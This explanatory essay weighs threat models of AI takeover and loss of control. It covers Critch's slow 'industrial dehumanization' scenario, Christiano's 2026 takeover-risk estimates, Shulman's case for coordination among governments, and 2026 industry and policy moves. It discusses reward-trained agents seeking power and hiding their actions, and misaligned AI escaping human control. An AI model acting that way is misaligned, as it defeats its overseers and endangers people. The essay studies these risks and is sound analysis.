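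In an online reply to the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if companies could align individual AI systems at little extra cost, and he cited comments Kosoy and Christiano made in 2021. He was more worried about a few people using AI to seize power. His objection is strongest if ordinary citizens have capable AI advisers of their own and enough political power left to act on the advice. The paper warns that this power could disappear before people use it.

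### Christiano's warning in 2026

In his reply to Critch, Christiano assumed that researchers would solve one-to-one alignment, but he explicitly made an exception for the case where this turns out to be hard. He is now much more worried about that case. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

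Christiano is concerned that AI may soon be able to do all AI research, and that within six months of doing so it could make more progress in algorithms than researchers have made in nearly a decade. He also notes that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

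In November he gave a less precise figure in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), saying that a takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported this under the title *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The November figure may not be an increase on his September figure of 4%, which is also closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms. He also said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

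These warnings concern the route to extinction that Critch calls loss of control, so they provide little support for the 50 points he assigns to industrial dehumanization. But they do make Christiano's 2021 reply less reassuring. According to Patel, he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI will find a solution during the rapid advance. This resembles Kosoy's idea of asking aligned AI to solve the bargaining problem, except that people would have to trust the AI's work before they had solved alignment.

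Christiano also thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will take coordination within and between countries. Constantin reported that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. Otherwise, if they later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their work and race ahead. So competition is central to his current concern too, though the disaster he fears is still misaligned AI escaping control.

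### What researchers should work on

In 2021 Critch wanted new researchers who cared about extinction risk to study how AI systems, companies and countries could bargain with and govern one another. He recommended work on fairness, transparency, multi-agent reinforcement learning (in which several AI systems learn by trial and error while interacting) and computational social choice (which studies how to combine many people's preferences). He argued that technology companies would already try hard to make their systems obey them, so an extra researcher could do more good on problems the companies were likely to neglect. He did not want Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields.

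Christiano thought alignment was neglected too. Few people were working on it, and he argued that early research would be especially valuable because a field is hard to expand quickly and AI might advance fast. He also doubted that companies' incentives would be enough, since customers might be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job. He supported work on cooperation, but expected more from studying how existing people and institutions coordinate than from the technical fields Critch favored. Critch replied that technical ideas could also help existing institutions, and pointed to blockchain contracts, which let parties commit to a deal through software they can all inspect.

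Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the Production Web story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that greatly reducing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would do slightly more good working on alignment, but that the researcher's interest in the subject mattered more. Critch agreed that interest mattered more, and suggested encouraging people to work on both problems.

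## Whether people could restrain the competition

Carl Shulman argued in the 2021 discussion of the Production Web that a few governments with honest AI advisers could stop such a race. He put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, China's at more than $14 trillion and the world's at more than $130 trillion. These figures give the two blocs about 42% of the total, but the true share was probably higher, because his world figure seems to be adjusted for price differences between countries and the others aren't. At market exchange rates, the world economy was about $85 trillion in 2020, and the two blocs had more than 60% of it. Shulman added that AI and computing were even more concentrated.

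These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction. If one-to-one alignment worked well enough that an AI adviser wouldn't lie to its own leader about a coming catastrophe, the leaders of every major power would learn that war or unregulated AI was likely to kill them along with everyone else. Their AI could help them suppress any company that tried to overthrow the state. Only a handful of powers would have to agree to slow down, and each could give up a lot by doing so and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman compared the leaders' motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, which is stronger than the altruism that ideal climate policy requires.

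He said this would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could block them. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue from national self-interest. They say racing creates dangers even for the winner, such as preventive war and AI that nobody can control. People who favor racing think states face the same dilemma as the two companies deciding whether to drop their checks. The paper illustrates this view with two states that get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. These numbers leave out the dangers to the winner.

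Suppose those dangers reduce the payoff of any state that races by 1.5, a number invented for illustration. A lone racer now gets 2.5, and two racers get 0.5 each. Each state does best by matching its rival, whether that means holding back (3 against 2.5) or racing (0.5 against 0). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. The leaders would need reliable information about each other as well as a warning about extinction.

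### Bad advice and slow decline

The commenter who described a Flash War started by trusted but incompetent military AI was not satisfied with Shulman's reply that leaders wouldn't delegate so completely. The commenter argued that leaders might see a system outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume it was also good at managing a nuclear standoff. Competition could push them to deploy it before anyone had checked, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not dare to do so in the middle of a very fast war.

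Shulman's point that AI good enough for the job should forecast the danger is convincing if leaders can test the forecasts. They can test forecasts of many small crises, but not of a nuclear war that has never happened.

Another participant thought the nuclear record was encouraging, because so many near misses without a war suggest a strong pressure away from the worst outcome. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, since fewer people would be alive to discuss it if such a war had happened. The conditions might also change. *ai takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid AI progress would make nuclear war more likely by giving states rational grounds to attack and by making it harder for leaders to reach a peaceful settlement.

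Critch replied that the decline would happen in steps too small to bring the leaders together. But an adviser that can forecast can predict the combined effect of small steps. Commenting on the slow route, a reader of his 2024 post similarly argued that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the difficulty is agreeing that extinction is coming and what to do about it. The reader added that AI could help with both, and that a decline lasting years would leave time to use that help. This is a good objection to the idea of a slow extinction that nobody notices, but it is weaker if people notice only after they have come to depend on the automated companies for food.

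### Rules on computing power

In 2023 a reader asked Critch how humanity could avoid the multipolar outcome. He said he had no success story. His best guess, which he called "not an optimistic one", was a worldwide system of rules or norms covering all use of computing power, with record-keeping and audits. It would even cover the computation in human brains, though brains would get special treatment. Its limits would have to leave people free to think and use AI but unable to destroy civilization. Critch thought setting those limits might take a new theory combining information theory, computational complexity and thermodynamics.

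Computing power is easier to regulate than ideas, because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips and only a few firms make the best ones. In a discussion of Critch's 2024 post, one reader doubted that this advantage would last, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods even if governments stopped all large training runs and new data centers. The reader expected that within ten years self-improving AI would run in small private data centers, then on home servers and finally on ordinary personal computers. To prevent this, the reader argued, governments would have to confiscate powerful computers, monitor internet traffic and inspect each other's secret military sites.

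Shulman's bargain also breaks down under that condition, when too many actors can build dangerous AI. Another participant agreed that a ten-year pause would be difficult but thought even one year would greatly improve humanity's chances. A year might be enough to make progress on loss of control, but it would do much less about industrial dehumanization, which competition could restart whenever the limits ended.

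### A lobby for humanity

By 2024 Critch was focusing on companies. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* also recommends social movements that celebrate humanity and laws that require human involvement in industry, but he considers companies more neglected and potentially more powerful. The post proposes "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", meaning that people would influence regulation as a special interest group, as industries do now. Healthcare, farming, education and entertainment companies make money only while there are people to serve, so they would have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. The plan also depends on these industries gaining enough from AI over the following five years or so for people to keep pace with machines.

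Critch chose healthcare partly for diplomatic reasons. He expected China and the United States to be less alarmed by the other's large lead in healthcare than by a lead in weapons, or in education and entertainment, which can spread propaganda. Medicine is also a demanding test of whether AI can look after people while respecting their consent. And he thinks that products change minds faster than arguments do, and that the release of GPT-4 in ChatGPT had far more effect on AI policy than all the earlier reports about AGI.

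One reader asked how people could keep up this kind of lobbying without economic, political or military power to enforce the results. Critch agreed that they couldn't. He wrote that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and that they still have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. He was trying to raise the 15% chance of survival, and people keep some power in any future where that effort succeeds.

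Critch identifies what survival requires but doesn't show that a healthcare industry can provide it. Patients influence the industry because they, their insurers or their governments pay it. If people lost their wages and governments stopped depending on them for taxes, hospitals would lose their customers and, with them, their lobbying budgets. The plan therefore depends on people keeping an income from property or public support. Healthcare companies could lobby for that income but couldn't supply it by themselves.

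Another critic said that machines can scale up much faster than anything built around human bodies, so industries that serve people would soon be a tiny part of the economy. In the critic's view, people would then survive only if those who controlled the larger machine industries chose to share the benefits. But small industries can win political favors when the people in them care more about an issue than anyone else does. This happens under governments that answer to voters, and Critch's plan depends on governments continuing to do so.

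### The developers' race in 2026

Critch's 50% for industrial dehumanization concerns the years after AGI, so the events of 2026 can test it only indirectly. A failure to agree now wouldn't refute Shulman, because today's leaders lack the highly capable, honest advisers his argument assumes. An agreement now wouldn't refute Critch either, because companies still need workers and customers. But Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would come early, among the people developing AI, and the events of 2026 are direct evidence about those.

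In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. Their statement resembles Critch's account of boards that each wish the others would slow down.

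In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

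In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect, but the estimate is small mainly because research continues during the delay.

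If the estimate is about right, Anthropic also gave up little of its research position, so the delay is weak evidence that a company will accept a serious loss for safety. Its other measures may matter more. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety, and the company will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

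Amodei also describes how competition could improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an Anthropic executive with a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that applicants and customers can see. The effect would be weaker in the economy Critch fears, where companies no longer recruit people.

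### Antitrust law and voluntary agreements

In 2021, Critch mentioned antitrust law as one reason why boards might fail to agree to keep control of their automated chief executives. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their allegation that the companies' leaders had made an illegal deal, largely on the day when three of them publicly supported Amodei's September proposal. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, which they say reduces the value of paid subscriptions, but not to a company slowing down alone.

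The suit's allegations are unproven, but they show how the law could hinder an agreement to slow down. Companies that slowed down together could avoid the loss of ground that each would suffer by lawfully slowing down alone, but they could face legal action. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

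The administration was no more receptive. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. All this supports Critch's remark about deals between companies but matters less to Shulman's argument, because governments can order a slowdown themselves and don't need an exemption from their own laws.

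So far governments have preferred voluntary promises to binding rules. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could make a later agreement easier to verify, but hiring them doesn't slow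 AI development.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, and Shulman's bargain depends most on those two governments.

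Those two governments have taken a smaller step. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. A similar wait for an agreement to limit AI would last well into the 2030s, when Critch expects most of the risk from industrial dehumanization to become unavoidable.

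### How far businesses have automated

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The figure is weak evidence of who makes decisions, because a business that uses AI to draft letters may count the same as one that lets AI run a department. Use is highest, above 60%, among computing and publishing firms, but Critch's machine economy depends on mining, freight, construction and other physical industries. Those industries would have to operate without people before they could stop needing people as customers.

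AI agents have also begun to buy things. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that their users connect. This removes a person from some transactions, as in the early stages of the Production Web, but the agents spend their users' money on their users' behalf. Evidence of a closed loop would have to come from trade between companies, with a growing share of sales that no person at either company approved and a falling share of output that reached a human customer.
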